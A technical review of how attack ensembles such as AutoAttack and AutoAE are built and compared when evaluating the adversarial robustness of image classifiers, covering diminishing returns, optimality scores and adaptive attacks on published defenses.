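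To find which order of two neighbouring attacks uses less compute, suppose S inputs remain. Attack j would break b_j of them and uses c_j compute per input, and attack k would break b_k and uses c_k. Running j first uses S·c_j + (S − b_j)·c_k in total, and running k first uses S·c_k + (S − b_k)·c_j. Running j first uses less if b_j/c_j is greater than b_k/c_k, so the attack that breaks more of the remaining inputs per unit of compute should go first. Swapping the two doesn't change the compute used by later attacks, because the same inputs remain either way.

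An attack's marginal gain, the number of inputs it adds to those already broken, depends on its place in the sequence, so even a strong attack can have a small gain. On the three adversarially trained models that Melis and colleagues attacked within 8/255, FAB-T came third and added at most two images out of 1,000. But when Croce and Hein ran each attack separately on the whole test set, FAB-T left the Mądry CIFAR-10 model with 44.75% robust accuracy, close to APGD-T's 44.28%. FAB-T added little when run third because APGD-T had already broken most of the images that FAB-T could break.

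Robust models take longer to test because more of their inputs go through every attack. Melis and colleagues count queries as forward passes (computing the model's output) plus backward passes (computing a gradient). One run of APGD-CE takes about 200 queries, and the nine runs of APGD-T take about 1,800. Their totals imply about 2,700 for FAB-T and 5,000 for Square Attack on each surviving input. Testing an input that withstands all four attacks therefore takes about 9,700 queries, compared with at most 200 for one that APGD-CE breaks.

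The table gives cumulative results for two of their models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, at a budget of 8/255 and without random starting points. One is a large adversarially trained network, trained partly on images from a generative model, and the other uses the k-winners-take-all defense.

| Attacks run so far | Adversarially trained: success | Queries per image | k-winners-take-all: success | Queries per image |
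|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% | 142 |
| + APGD-T | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% | 629 |
| + FAB-T | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

On the adversarially trained model, FAB-T and Square Attack took 1,893 of the 2,449 seconds and broke no additional images. With 1,000 images, a gain of a few hundredths of a point would not show up, but the results for the other two adversarially trained models were similar.

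*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* reduces computation by stopping early on images that seem hard to break and choosing starting points suited to the model. On nearly 50 models, the method used about a tenth of the iterations of existing attacks and still found lower robust accuracy. Images it stops attacking are counted as robust, so the result is still an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

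### The 2020 test

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 recent papers. The 49 deterministic models, 43 trained for ℓ∞ robustness and 6 for ℓ2, covered MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They tested the randomized models separately with modified settings.

AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of the 49 deterministic models. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8 of those. The exception was a model with a reported accuracy of 52.81%, for which AutoAttack gave 52.84%. That model's original evaluation used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, which takes far more compute than AutoAttack.

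Some of the differences are only partly due to the attacks. Some papers had tested on only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain three of the models because they could not get the originals. One of the retrained models had the largest drop, from 64.25% to 0.00% on MNIST. Without those three, 11 of the remaining 46 models still fell by more than 10 points.

Most of the reduction in accuracy came from using a stronger attack rather than from pooling. One CIFAR-10 model, trained with bilateral adversarial training, had a reported accuracy of 66.9% and a pooled accuracy of 26.93%. FAB-T alone lowered it to 29.10%, so the stronger attack accounts for 37.80 points of the drop and pooling for the other 2.17. APGD-T alone gave a lower accuracy than reported for 45 of the 49 models.

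### How far the best attack falls short of the pool

Croce and Hein list each model's accuracy under each attack, so we can compare the best single attack directly with the pool. Here are seven of their models, with robust accuracy in percent. The budgets are 0.3 for the MNIST model, 0.031 for k-winners-take-all and 8/255 for the rest.

| Model | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | Pooled | Gap |
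|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 0.24 |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 0.01 |
| Provably trained MNIST model | 98.38 | 95.32 | 94.88 | 96.84 | 93.97 | 93.96 | 0.01 |
| Modified training loss | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Jacobian regularization | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
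| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 2.17 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 1.94 |

The four attacks agree most closely on the MNIST model, where their results are within 3 points of each other. On the two models in the top rows, the three gradient-based attacks are close together and Square Attack is several points weaker, which is normal for an attack that doesn't use gradients.

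Across all 49 models, the gap between the best single attack and the pool ranges from 0 to 2.17 points. The median is 0.02 points, or two images in a test set of 10,000. The gap is below 0.1 points on 32 models and above 1 point on only five. This supports Carlini and colleagues' view that pooling often changes the result very little.

The small gaps are no reason to run only one attack, because the best single attack is known only after all of them have run. APGD-T was best or tied for best on 35 models, Square Attack was best on nine and FAB-T on five. An evaluator who had picked one attack in advance could have fallen far short of the best of the four, by up to 89.48 points with APGD-CE, 88.54 with Square Attack, 58.84 with FAB-T and 11.90 with APGD-T.

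A small gap can mean that the attacks all work well, as on the Mądry model, or that some break everything while others fail, as on the model with the modified training loss. On the model with bilateral adversarial training, even the best attacks missed many images that another attack broke. FAB-T missed 217 and APGD-T missed 280.

### What disagreement suggests about gradient masking

Large gaps between the best single attack and the pool mostly appear on models that also show other signs of masking. On nine of the 49 models, the share of inputs left unbroken was at least 19 points higher for APGD-CE than for the best attack. The gap between the best attack and the pool was above 0.5 points on seven of these nine, and zero on the other two because a single attack broke every input. Among the remaining 40 models, the gap exceeded 0.5 points only once, at 0.72. This pattern comes from one set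 of defenses over a few years of research, so 0.5 points is not a general threshold for masking.

The model with the modified training loss shows that masking can occur even when the gap is small. The spread between the individual attacks is more informative, and which attack fails gives a clue to the cause. If APGD-CE is far weaker than APGD-T, the loss is probably at fault, often because of the scale of the raw scores. If FAB-T leaves accuracy at its clean level, as it did on k-winners-take-all, the gradients of the raw scores themselves do not help locate the boundary.

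When Square Attack breaks images that the gradient-based attacks missed, the result is an especially useful warning. Gradient-free attacks use less information, so Carlini and colleagues expect them to do worse on almost every model and to break very few additional images. On k-winners-take-all, Melis and colleagues found that Square Attack added between 9.6 and 10.9 points after the other three attacks, depending on the settings. On their three adversarially trained models, it added at most 0.1 points.

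MNIST results are harder to interpret. Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on eight of the nine MNIST models and tied for strongest on the ninth, and some of these models had ordinary adversarial training. Part of its advantage comes from the short search that AutoAttack allows the gradient-based attacks. On the Mądry MNIST model, accuracy was 88.56% under Square Attack and 90.57% under APGD-CE. Five restarts lowered the APGD-CE figure to 89.40%, more than half of the way to Square Attack's result. On another MNIST model, five restarts lowered it from 94.05% to 92.45%, while Square Attack reached 88.00%, so a longer search explains much less of the difference. When Square Attack breaks examples that the earlier attacks missed, the result is therefore worth investigating but doesn't identify the cause.

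If the last attack in an ensemble breaks many images that the others missed, the ensemble has probably missed more. Carlini and colleagues recommend looking at the images that only the gradient-free attack broke, checking whether they have anything in common, and working out why the other attacks missed them. The gradient-based attacks may need more steps, more restarts or a different loss. Square Attack may also break more images with a larger query budget. With 10,000 queries and 10 restarts instead of one run of 5,000 queries, it lowered the accuracy of k-winners-take-all to 8.0% on 500 images, compared with the 18.50% that AutoAttack had measured.

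## Diminishing returns and choosing attacks under a compute budget

AutoAttack runs all four of its attacks on every model, even when the later ones add nothing, as on the large adversarially trained network in the previous section. An evaluator with limited compute could instead choose which attacks to run, and for how long, based on what each one adds. Running other attacks first can only reduce that amount or leave it unchanged.

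### Why an attack's gain can only shrink

Let Sₖ be the set of inputs that attack k breaks. An ensemble E breaks every input that belongs to at least one of its attacks' sets, so its pooled success rate over n inputs is:

F(E) = (number of inputs in the union of the sets Sₖ, for k in E) / n

A function that counts how many items a collection of sets covers is a coverage function. The marginal gain of a new attack is the part of its set that the union doesn't already contain. If the evaluator first adds other attacks to the ensemble, the union grows, and the new attack has fewer inputs left to add. This property is called submodularity. For any attack k, any ensemble E and any larger ensemble E′ that contains E:

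F(E′ + k) − F(E′) ≤ F(E + k) − F(E)

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) prove this one input at a time in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. For a single input, an ensemble scores 1 if any of its attacks breaks it and 0 otherwise, so adding k raises the score by either 1 or 0. If adding k to E raises the score by 1, the inequality holds because the gain on E′ can't be more than 1. If it raises the score by 0, either E already broke the input, so E′ did too, or k can't break it. The gain on E′ is 0 in both cases. Averaging over all the inputs gives the inequality.

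In the example with ten inputs, attacks A, B and C gain 4, 1 and 0 inputs when run in that order, but if B runs first, it gains 3 and A gains only 2. An attack's gain is therefore a poor measure of how much the ensemble would lose without it. A gains the most when it runs first, but the evaluator could drop it and still break the same five inputs, because B breaks inputs 3 to 5 and C breaks inputs 1 and 2. Dropping B would lose input 5, which no other attack breaks.

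Submodularity means that a given attack adds no more to a larger ensemble than to a smaller one contained in it. It doesn't imply that gains fall steadily along a fixed sequence of different attacks. On the k-winners-take-all defense, FAB-T ran third and added nothing, and then Square Attack added 10.9 points. An evaluator who stopped at the first attack with no gain would have missed Square Attack's contribution.

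The proof also assumes that an attack's result on an input doesn't depend on which attacks ran earlier. Liu and colleagues fix the random seeds of all their attacks so that each one always gives the same result.

### AutoAE: the most successes per iteration

Liu and colleagues use this property in AutoAE, a method that builds an ensemble automatically. It needs a model, a sample of images that the model classifies correctly, a pool of candidate attacks, and a cap on the total number of iterations. It chooses pairs, each consisting of an attack and a number of iterations, as follows:

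1. Start with an empty ensemble.
2. For every available pair, count the images it would break that the ensemble hasn't broken yet, and divide by the pair's iterations.
3. Add the pair with the highest ratio. If several pairs tie, take the one with the fewest iterations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the best pair breaks no further images or would push the total over the cap.
5. Remove any pair whose attack also appears in the ensemble with more iterations.

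Suppose attack A needs 10 iterations to break inputs 1 and 2, and 40 iterations to break inputs 3 and 4 as well. Attack B needs 20 iterations and attack C needs 100.

| Pair | Inputs it breaks | Gain per iteration, round 1 | Gain per iteration, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10 iterations | 1, 2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| A, 40 iterations | 1 to 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| B, 20 iterations | 3 to 5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
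| C, 100 iterations | 1, 2 | 0.02 | 0 |

AutoAE picks the short run of A in the first round and B in the second. Together they break all five breakable inputs, so it stops after 30 iterations. An evaluator who always picked the pair with the most new successes, however many iterations it took, would have started with the long run of A and needed 60 iterations.

For AutoAE, the evaluator can run every pair of attack and iteration count once on the sample and store the results in a table with one row per input and one column per pair. Each round then only involves counting. Liu and colleagues allowed eight iteration counts per attack, which gives 40 columns for the five attacks in their ℓ∞ pool.

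The clean-up in step 5 loses nothing if a longer run of an attack breaks every image that a shorter run breaks. This holds when the longer run continues the shorter one, but APGD spaces its step-size checks according to the planned length of the run, so a longer run can take a different path. An evaluator can test this assumption with the stored table.

### What the guarantees cover

Liu and colleagues prove that AutoAE's ensemble achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the success rate of the best possible ensemble that uses the same number of iterations. Suppose AutoAE uses T iterations in total, and at some stage its success rate is Δ below the best ensemble's. Adding the whole best ensemble would close this gap using at most T iterations, a gain of at least Δ/T per iteration. By submodularity, at least one pair of attack and iteration count in the best ensemble would gain that much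 per iteration if added alone. AutoAE picks the pair with the highest gain per iteration, so a pair with t iterations closes at least a fraction t/T of the gap.

If AutoAE adds m pairs with t₁ … tₘ iterations, the share of the gap that remains is at most:

(1 − t₁/T) · (1 − t₂/T) · … · (1 − tₘ/T) ≤ (1 − 1/m)ᵐ < 1/e

The first inequality holds because the iterations add up to T, so the product is largest when all the pairs are equally long. Liu and colleagues note that beating 1 − 1/e on problems of this type is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to have a better general guarantee.

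This is a weak guarantee by the standards of robustness evaluation. If the best ensemble lowers a model's accuracy from 92.23% to 66.53%, an ensemble that achieves only 63% of that drop would leave accuracy at about 76%. Researchers argue over differences of a tenth of a point. But the guarantee matters only if AutoAE runs out of iterations. If it stops because no pair adds anything, submodularity implies that no combination of pairs would either, so the ensemble breaks every image in the sample that any pair can break.

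Their second guarantee concerns the number of iterations an ensemble uses before it breaks an input, averaged over the inputs. In the example, if each attack succeeds on its last iteration, running A for 10 iterations and then B for 20 breaks inputs 1 and 2 at iteration 10 and the other three at iteration 30, for an average of 22. Running B first gives 24. As the cap on iterations goes to infinity, AutoAE's average is at most four times the lowest possible. Liu and colleagues omit the proof and refer to a 2007 paper by Streeter and Golovin. Their formula for the average is also infinite if any input survives the ensemble, so read literally, the guarantee is uninformative for a model that withstands some attacks, and useful only for the inputs that the pool can break.

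Both guarantees compare AutoAE's ensemble only with other ensembles made from the same pool of attacks and the same choice of iteration counts. They hold only for the model and images used to build the ensemble, so whether it also works on other models has to be tested.

### AutoAE on 45 defenses

Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and two adversarially trained models that ranked only 49th and 14th on their RobustBench leaderboards. The pool contained APGD with two losses, FAB, the Carlini–Wagner attack, a multi-targeted attack and, for ℓ2 only, DDN. Each ensemble could use at most 1,000 iterations, and each attack ran without restarts. After the clean-up, the ℓ∞ ensemble contained four attacks and the ℓ2 ensemble three.

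They then ran both ensembles, without adjustment, on 45 of the strongest defenses on RobustBench as of January 2022. AutoAE found a lower robust accuracy than any previously reported for 29 of the defenses, and it never did worse than AutoAttack. This suggests that an ensemble built on weak models can also work against stronger ones, at least when the defenses are broadly similar.

Most of AutoAE's improvements over AutoAttack were tiny. On the top CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy fell from 66.58% to 66.53%, or five images out of 10,000. The median improvement over the 45 defenses was 0.04 points, and on 11 of them the two ensembles gave identical results. The improvement exceeded 0.2 points on only six defenses. The largest drop was from 67.68% to 64.40%, on an ℓ2 model, and the next largest was from 26.24% to 24.80%, on an ImageNet model. AutoAE's more useful result is therefore that it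 matched or slightly improved on AutoAttack's figures with a short search, capped at 1,000 iterations.

Liu and colleagues report one result that doesn't fit this pattern. When they ran AutoAE directly on the top CIFAR-10 model, instead of building the ensemble on a weaker one, they measured a robust accuracy of 46.3%, about 20 points below their earlier figure of 66.53%. The new ensemble drew its four attacks from the same pool and ran them for between 126 and 250 iterations. A different choice of iteration counts can hardly explain such a large drop on a model that had already withstood AutoAttack. Without a replication, the 46.3% figure is weak evidence about the model's robustness.

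### Feeding one attack's output into the next

AutoAE starts every attack from the original image. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) instead chains attacks, starting each one from the previous attack's output. Even if the first attack fails, it may move the image close to the boundary between two classes, where the next attack can succeed more easily. Between attacks, the method clips or rescales the accumulated change to keep it within the perturbation budget.

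A genetic algorithm searches for a good chain of attacks by repeatedly recombining and modifying the better candidates. For ℓ∞ attacks, each link has seven options for the attack (including doing nothing), eight for the perturbation budget and eight for the number of steps. This gives 7 × 8 × 8 = 448 choices per link and about 90 million chains of length three. The search took three GPU-days. The best ℓ∞ chain ran a multi-targeted attack twice, for 50 and 25 steps, and then a Carlini–Wagner attack for 125.

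The method also pools the intermediate results, so an image counts as broken if any attack in the sequence breaks it. Mao and colleagues report the following results on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at 8/255. The last column is their own count of the gradients each method needs.

| Method | Robust accuracy | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Best single attack in the pool | 50.12% | 900 |
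| Three attacks run separately and pooled | 49.58% | 800 |
| Three attacks chained | 49.18% | 800 |
| AutoAttack | 49.25% | 4,850 |

The chain beat the separate attacks on all seven CIFAR-10 defenses tested, by 0.20 to 0.86 points, but the result depends on which attacks the separate ensemble contains. On the 13 of their defenses for which Liu and colleagues had composite-attack figures, AutoAE's separately run attacks gave lower robust accuracy on nine, the same on three and higher on one. The composite attacks had the advantage of a new search for each defense, while AutoAE used one fixed ensemble per norm.

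Chaining attacks breaks the diminishing-returns property. An attack that fails on every example when started from the original image may succeed when started from another attack's output, so adding it to a chain can help more than adding it to an empty ensemble. The greedy argument for AutoAE therefore doesn't apply to choosing the attacks within a chain, but it still applies to choosing among finished chains if each chain counts as one attack in the pool.

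Overlap between attacks matters in chains too. Mao and colleagues found that combining plain PGD with a momentum version almost never helped, because both follow the same principle and maximize the same loss. The search paired the multi-targeted attack with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss.

In a contest to classify images as birds or bicycles, attackers could alter the images without a norm limit. Two defenses kept nearly 100% accuracy against image corruptions, spatial changes and a gradient-free attack when each was used alone. A chain that added fog twice and then ran the gradient-free attack reduced the accuracy of both defenses to about zero. Better search explains only part of this drop. Without a norm limit, the changes from each step accumulate, so the chain can reach images that none of the single attacks could. These images count as adversarial examples only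 if the threat model allows all the changes at once and a person would still recognize the object.

### How close an attack comes to the whole pool

AutoAE works at one fixed ε. Choosing attacks for the entire curve of robust accuracy against ε requires a score that covers all of it. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) developed such a score for gradient-based attacks in *AttackBench*. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with at most 2,000 queries per image, counting forward and backward passes. For each image, they took the smallest change that any attack had found, which is the pooled distance defined earlier. The curve of these distances is the attack frontier.

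They call their score optimality. It compares the area under an attack's curve with the area under the frontier:

Optimality = (A₀ · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A₀ · ε₀ − area under the frontier)

Here A₀ is the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The product A₀ · ε₀ is the area under the curve of an attack that finds no adversarial examples up to ε₀, so that attack scores 0%. An attack that finds the smallest known change for every image scores 100%.

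In the earlier example with attacks D and E, the largest pooled distance is 11, so ε₀ is 11, and the area under the frontier is the mean pooled distance, 5.4. Clean accuracy is 80%, so A₀ · ε₀ is 8.8. The area for D is 6.0, slightly below its mean distance of 6.2, because its distance of 12 counts only as 11. D's optimality is (8.8 − 6.0) / (8.8 − 5.4), or 82%. E has an area of 6.4 and an optimality of 71%. An attack loses optimality for breaking an image with a larger change than necessary, as well as for missing it, so an optimality of 99% doesn't mean that the attack missed 1% of the images.

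Cinà and colleagues averaged this score over five models on CIFAR-10. The best single attack scored 97.6% for ℓ∞, 92.9% for ℓ2, 93.2% for ℓ1 and 98.4% for ℓ0. No attack reached 100% for any norm, which they take as support for combining attacks.

The results also show diminishing returns within a single attack. For ℓ∞, a single-step FGSM attack with a search over budgets reached 62.9% with about 60 queries, while APGD needed about 1,530 queries to reach 97.5%.

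Query count is an imperfect measure of compute. For ℓ2, DDN and APGD both had an optimality of 92.9%, but DDN used about 2,000 queries in 278 seconds and APGD used about 1,530 in 709 seconds. An evaluator would therefore choose APGD under a query budget but DDN under a GPU-time budget.

The choice of implementation also matters. For ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code reached 90.9% optimality, while the version in the ART library reached about 26%. ART used five random starts by default instead of one, so it ran out of queries before trying smaller perturbation budgets. For ℓ∞ on ImageNet, the original code reached 39.1%, compared with 97% for another library's version, which used a different default loss. A greedy method can only choose from the implementations in its pool, so it may pass over a good algorithm because the available version is badly configured.

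### Choosing an ensemble for the whole curve

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) uses the optimality score to build ensembles. Its algorithm searches for the ensemble with the highest average score over a set of models within a total query budget. Like AutoAE, it is greedy, but AutoAE counts the full length of a pair even if a shorter run of the same attack is already in the ensemble. This algorithm divides the gain by only the added queries, so extending a run from 400 to 600 queries counts as 200.

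The pool has seven minimum-change attacks, including a new version of APGD that searches for the smallest successful change in one run. Most can also run with five random restarts, and all can run against each of the nine most probable wrong classes. Running one attack in every variant takes 15 runs, or 15,000 queries per image at the limit of 1,000 queries per run. The greedy algorithm assigned queries in steps of 100, and Scionis and colleagues recorded the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Each ensemble extends the previous one, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and continue later, reusing all the earlier work.

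This score also has diminishing returns because the ensemble keeps the smallest change found so far for each image, and the smaller that change is, the less another attack can improve on it. The algorithm uses this when dividing queries among the attacks. For ℓ1, the FMN attack received 100 queries for its main run in all three ensembles, and most of the additional queries went to restarts of other attacks.

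Scionis and colleagues checked whether the ensembles carry over to new models by building them on 17 defenses and testing them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. The average optimality of the two groups differed by at most 0.4 points for every norm and budget. The ensembles therefore generalize well to other models of this kind, nearly all of which are adversarially trained networks from the same public collections.

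For the held-out models, the average optimality (in percent) was:

| Norm | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries | Gain from 4,000 to 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 99.29 | 99.47 | 99.57 | 0.28 |
| ℓ2 | 98.83 | 99.36 | 99.56 | 0.73 |
| ℓ1 | 97.83 | 98.61 | 98.94 | 1.12 |
| ℓ0 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 99.3 | 2.1 |

For every norm, going from 8,000 to 12,000 queries improved optimality by about half as much as going from 4,000 to 8,000, or less.

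### Comparison with AutoAttack at one budget

Optimality favours these ensembles, because the frontier comes from the same pool and doesn't include AutoAttack. Comparing robust accuracy at the standard ε avoids that problem. With 12,000 queries, the ensembles lowered robust accuracy on the held-out models by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack for ℓ2 and 0.6 points more for ℓ1. For ℓ∞ they did 0.2 points worse than AutoAttack, and matched or beat it on only five of the 13 models. Most of the ℓ2 advantage came from three ImageNet models, with differences of 3.9 to 4.8 points, while the other ten models averaged about 0.7.

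Tripling the queries changed the ℓ∞ results little. The ensemble with 4,000 queries was already just 0.3 points behind AutoAttack on average. Across all 30 models, the largest ℓ∞ improvement over AutoAttack was 0.5 points.

For ℓ∞ on the held-out models, AutoAttack used from 192 queries per image, on a model with no robustness, to 6,691. The new ensembles use their full budget on every image, so the smallest one used 4,000 queries per image to reach the same 0.0% robust accuracy on the model with no robustness. An evaluator who needs only one ℓ∞ figure at the standard ε therefore has little reason to switch. But the ensembles produce the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, while AutoAttack has to run again at each ε. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε per model to approximate the curve.

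The query budget also excludes the compute needed to build an ensemble, which requires running every attack in the pool on all the models used for construction. Evaluators who use the published ensembles can skip this step. Anyone adding an attack to the pool has to run only the new one, because the earlier results can be stored.

Because the ensembles are nested, an evaluator can sometimes reject a defense early. If a new defense's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defense's curve after 12,000, the remaining 8,000 queries cannot raise the new curve. Scionis and colleagues show a pair of ℓ∞ models where this saves two thirds of the queries. The conclusion is specific to the ensemble, because a stronger attack might lower the established defense's curve.

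### Why returns flatten sooner for some norms

For ℓ∞, the ensemble reached 99.29% optimality with 4,000 queries, which left little to gain. ℓ2 started lower and reached almost the same level at 12,000 queries. Scionis and colleagues suggest that ℓ∞ attacks are close to saturation at low budgets because researchers have used this norm so much to evaluate and train models. They don't test this explanation, but it fits some of the results. For ℓ∞, the gain from 4,000 to 12,000 queries averaged 0.14 points on the eight held-out CIFAR-10 models, the most heavily studied setting, and 0.49 points on the five ImageNet models.

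The AttackBench scores also fit this pattern for three of the four norms. The best single ℓ∞ attack came much closer to its frontier than the best ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack, which left less for other attacks to add. An evaluator with few queries would therefore lose little by running one or two good ℓ∞ attacks, but would need a broader mix for ℓ1 and ℓ2. The query allocations of Scionis and colleagues only partly support this. For ℓ2, even the smallest ensemble spreads its queries over four attacks. For ℓ1, most queries go to restarts of a few attacks, so the difficulty seems to come more from local searches getting stuck than from a lack of variety.

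ℓ0 contradicts the simple version of this account. Its best single attack, σ-zero, had the highest optimality of any norm in AttackBench's CIFAR-10 results, yet ℓ0 gained the most from extra queries in the later study. The likely reason is that AttackBench tested only six implementations for ℓ0, compared with 33 for ℓ∞. The second-best ℓ0 attack scored only 85.3%, so σ-zero largely determined the frontier it was compared with. Scionis and colleagues then ran σ-zero with restarts and target classes, and these extra runs received 7,600 of the 12,000 queries in the largest ℓ0 ensemble. The frontier had more room below it than the earlier score suggested.

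Some of the ℓ0 gain came from models trained to resist ℓ0 attacks. On the one such model in the held-out group, optimality rose from 92.5% to 98.1%, while on four of the five ImageNet models it was already at least 99% with 4,000 queries. Average gains for a norm can therefore hide large differences between models, and evaluators testing a defense designed for one norm should expect to need more queries than the average suggests. When a model's curve stops falling, the pool has little left to add on that model, though an attack outside the pool could still lower the curve.

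## Weaknesses that every attack in the pool shares

When new attacks stop breaking more inputs, there may be few breakable inputs left, or every attack in the pool may fail on the remaining ones for the same reason. The worst-case score levels off in both cases. Pooling helps when attacks fail on different inputs, but it can't correct a failure they all share.

Suppose each attack in a pool misses 37% of the inputs that can be broken. If the misses were independent, m attacks would together miss a share of 0.37ᵐ. Now suppose instead that 10% of the breakable inputs defeat every attack in the pool, and that each attack independently misses 30% of the rest. One attack still misses 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 37%, but m attacks together miss:

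0.1 + 0.9 · 0.3ᵐ

| Attacks run | Missed if failures are independent | Missed if 10% defeat every attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 10.0% |

In the right-hand column, the fifth attack newly breaks only 0.5% of the breakable inputs, so an evaluator would probably stop there. But the pool has missed about 15 times as many inputs as it would if the attacks failed independently, and more attacks of the same kind would never break the last 10%.

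### Thirteen published defenses

An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) wrote adaptive attacks for thirteen defenses from leading machine learning conferences and circumvented all of them. They reported on every defense they picked, but they picked them to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for defenses in general.

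According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost all of the original defense papers already included adaptive attacks, though the case studies in their own paper describe three with no explicit analysis of this kind. They found that researchers commonly reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without working out how to adapt it to the new one. The successful attacks needed no new techniques, only a better choice of objective, optimizer and settings.

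Here are four of the defenses, all tested on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm:

| Defense | Budget | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack | Main problem with the earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | Too few steps, and too little variety |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Gradients valid only very close to each point |
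| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% | Numerically unstable gradients |
| One detector per class | 8/255 | 55% | 37% | An objective that could rise without fooling the model |

The error-correcting defense trains several networks, each of which answers a yes-or-no question about the class, and picks the class whose expected answers best match the networks' answers. Its code passed the networks' outputs through a chain of exponentials and logarithms, which made the gradients unreliable for any attack that used them. Removing the unnecessary functions and switching to a margin loss reduced accuracy under attack to below 20%. Tramèr and colleagues then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, ran each attack five times and kept any success found during the attack, which reduced accuracy to below 5%.

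The original paper reported that the model kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image grey. The paper cited the same accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell rapidly as the budget grew.

### A long list of similar attacks

The diverse ensemble combines several networks trained to assign different probabilities to the wrong classes. The original evaluation used many attacks, but three of them, BIM, PGD and MIM, are almost the same. BIM is PGD without a random start, and MIM adds momentum. Tramèr and colleagues note that if one of them fails, the others probably will too.

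All three used 10 steps of size ε/10. An attack that starts from the original image can therefore change a pixel value by the full ε only if all 10 steps move it in the same direction. A random start can put the pixel even further from the value the attack needs, which may explain why PGD did worse than BIM in the original paper. Tramèr and colleagues found that result odd.

They improved the attack in stages:

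| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel & Bethge attack added | 5% |
| Brendel & Bethge attack repeated on the survivors | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 iterations brought no further improvement, so an evaluator who only kept adding iterations would have stopped at 10% on a model with no robustness. The Brendel & Bethge attack starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Because PGD starts close to the original, the two attacks are less likely to get stuck in the same places.

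Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on this defense at a budget of 0.02 and measured 0.00% robust accuracy, where the original paper reported 30.4%. APGD-CE, APGD-T and FAB-T each left at most 0.18% of images unbroken, while Square Attack left 88.55%. A varied ensemble with sensible settings would therefore have exposed the defense without a tailored attack, mainly through its gradient-based attacks.

### Gradients that are valid only at one point

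The k-winners-take-all defense is harder for a standard ensemble to attack. The version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked keeps the largest 10% of the outputs in each layer. They plotted the model's margin along a random direction and found plateaus separated by sudden jumps, even though the input changed by at most 0.1% of its range. When they ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

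The loss here is like a staircase, which climbs even though its slope is zero at almost every point. Measuring the height at many points over a wide area reveals the upward direction. The tailored attack does this by estimating, at every step, the average slope of the cross-entropy loss around the current image from 20,000 random perturbations, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255. This smooths out the jumps and leaves a direction that PGD can follow.

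After 100 steps, the ordinarily trained network had 0% accuracy, compared with the 13.1% claimed in the original paper. The adversarially trained network had 0.16% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this defense makes adversarial training worse.

Croce and Hein's fixed ensemble, AutoAttack, exposed most of the weakness but not all of it. On a different network with the same defense, it reduced robust accuracy from the reported 52.4% to 18.50%, and a longer Square Attack reduced it to 8.0%. Because the networks differ, the remaining gap to the tailored attack's 0.16% can't be attributed entirely to the attacks. The tailored attack also used two million model evaluations per image (20,000 perturbations at each of 100 steps), about 200 times as many as AutoAttack uses on an image it fails to break.

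### Objectives that reward the wrong thing

An attack can also fail because its objective does not match the criterion for success, which is sometimes true of cross-entropy. Every attack with the same objective has this problem.

One of the thirteen defenses trains a separate detector for each class. The model picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the input if that score is too low. The original attack maximized the highest wrong-class score. If the correct detector scores 5 and the best wrong one scores 3, a change that adds 4 to both raises the objective from 3 to 7, but the model still picks the correct class.

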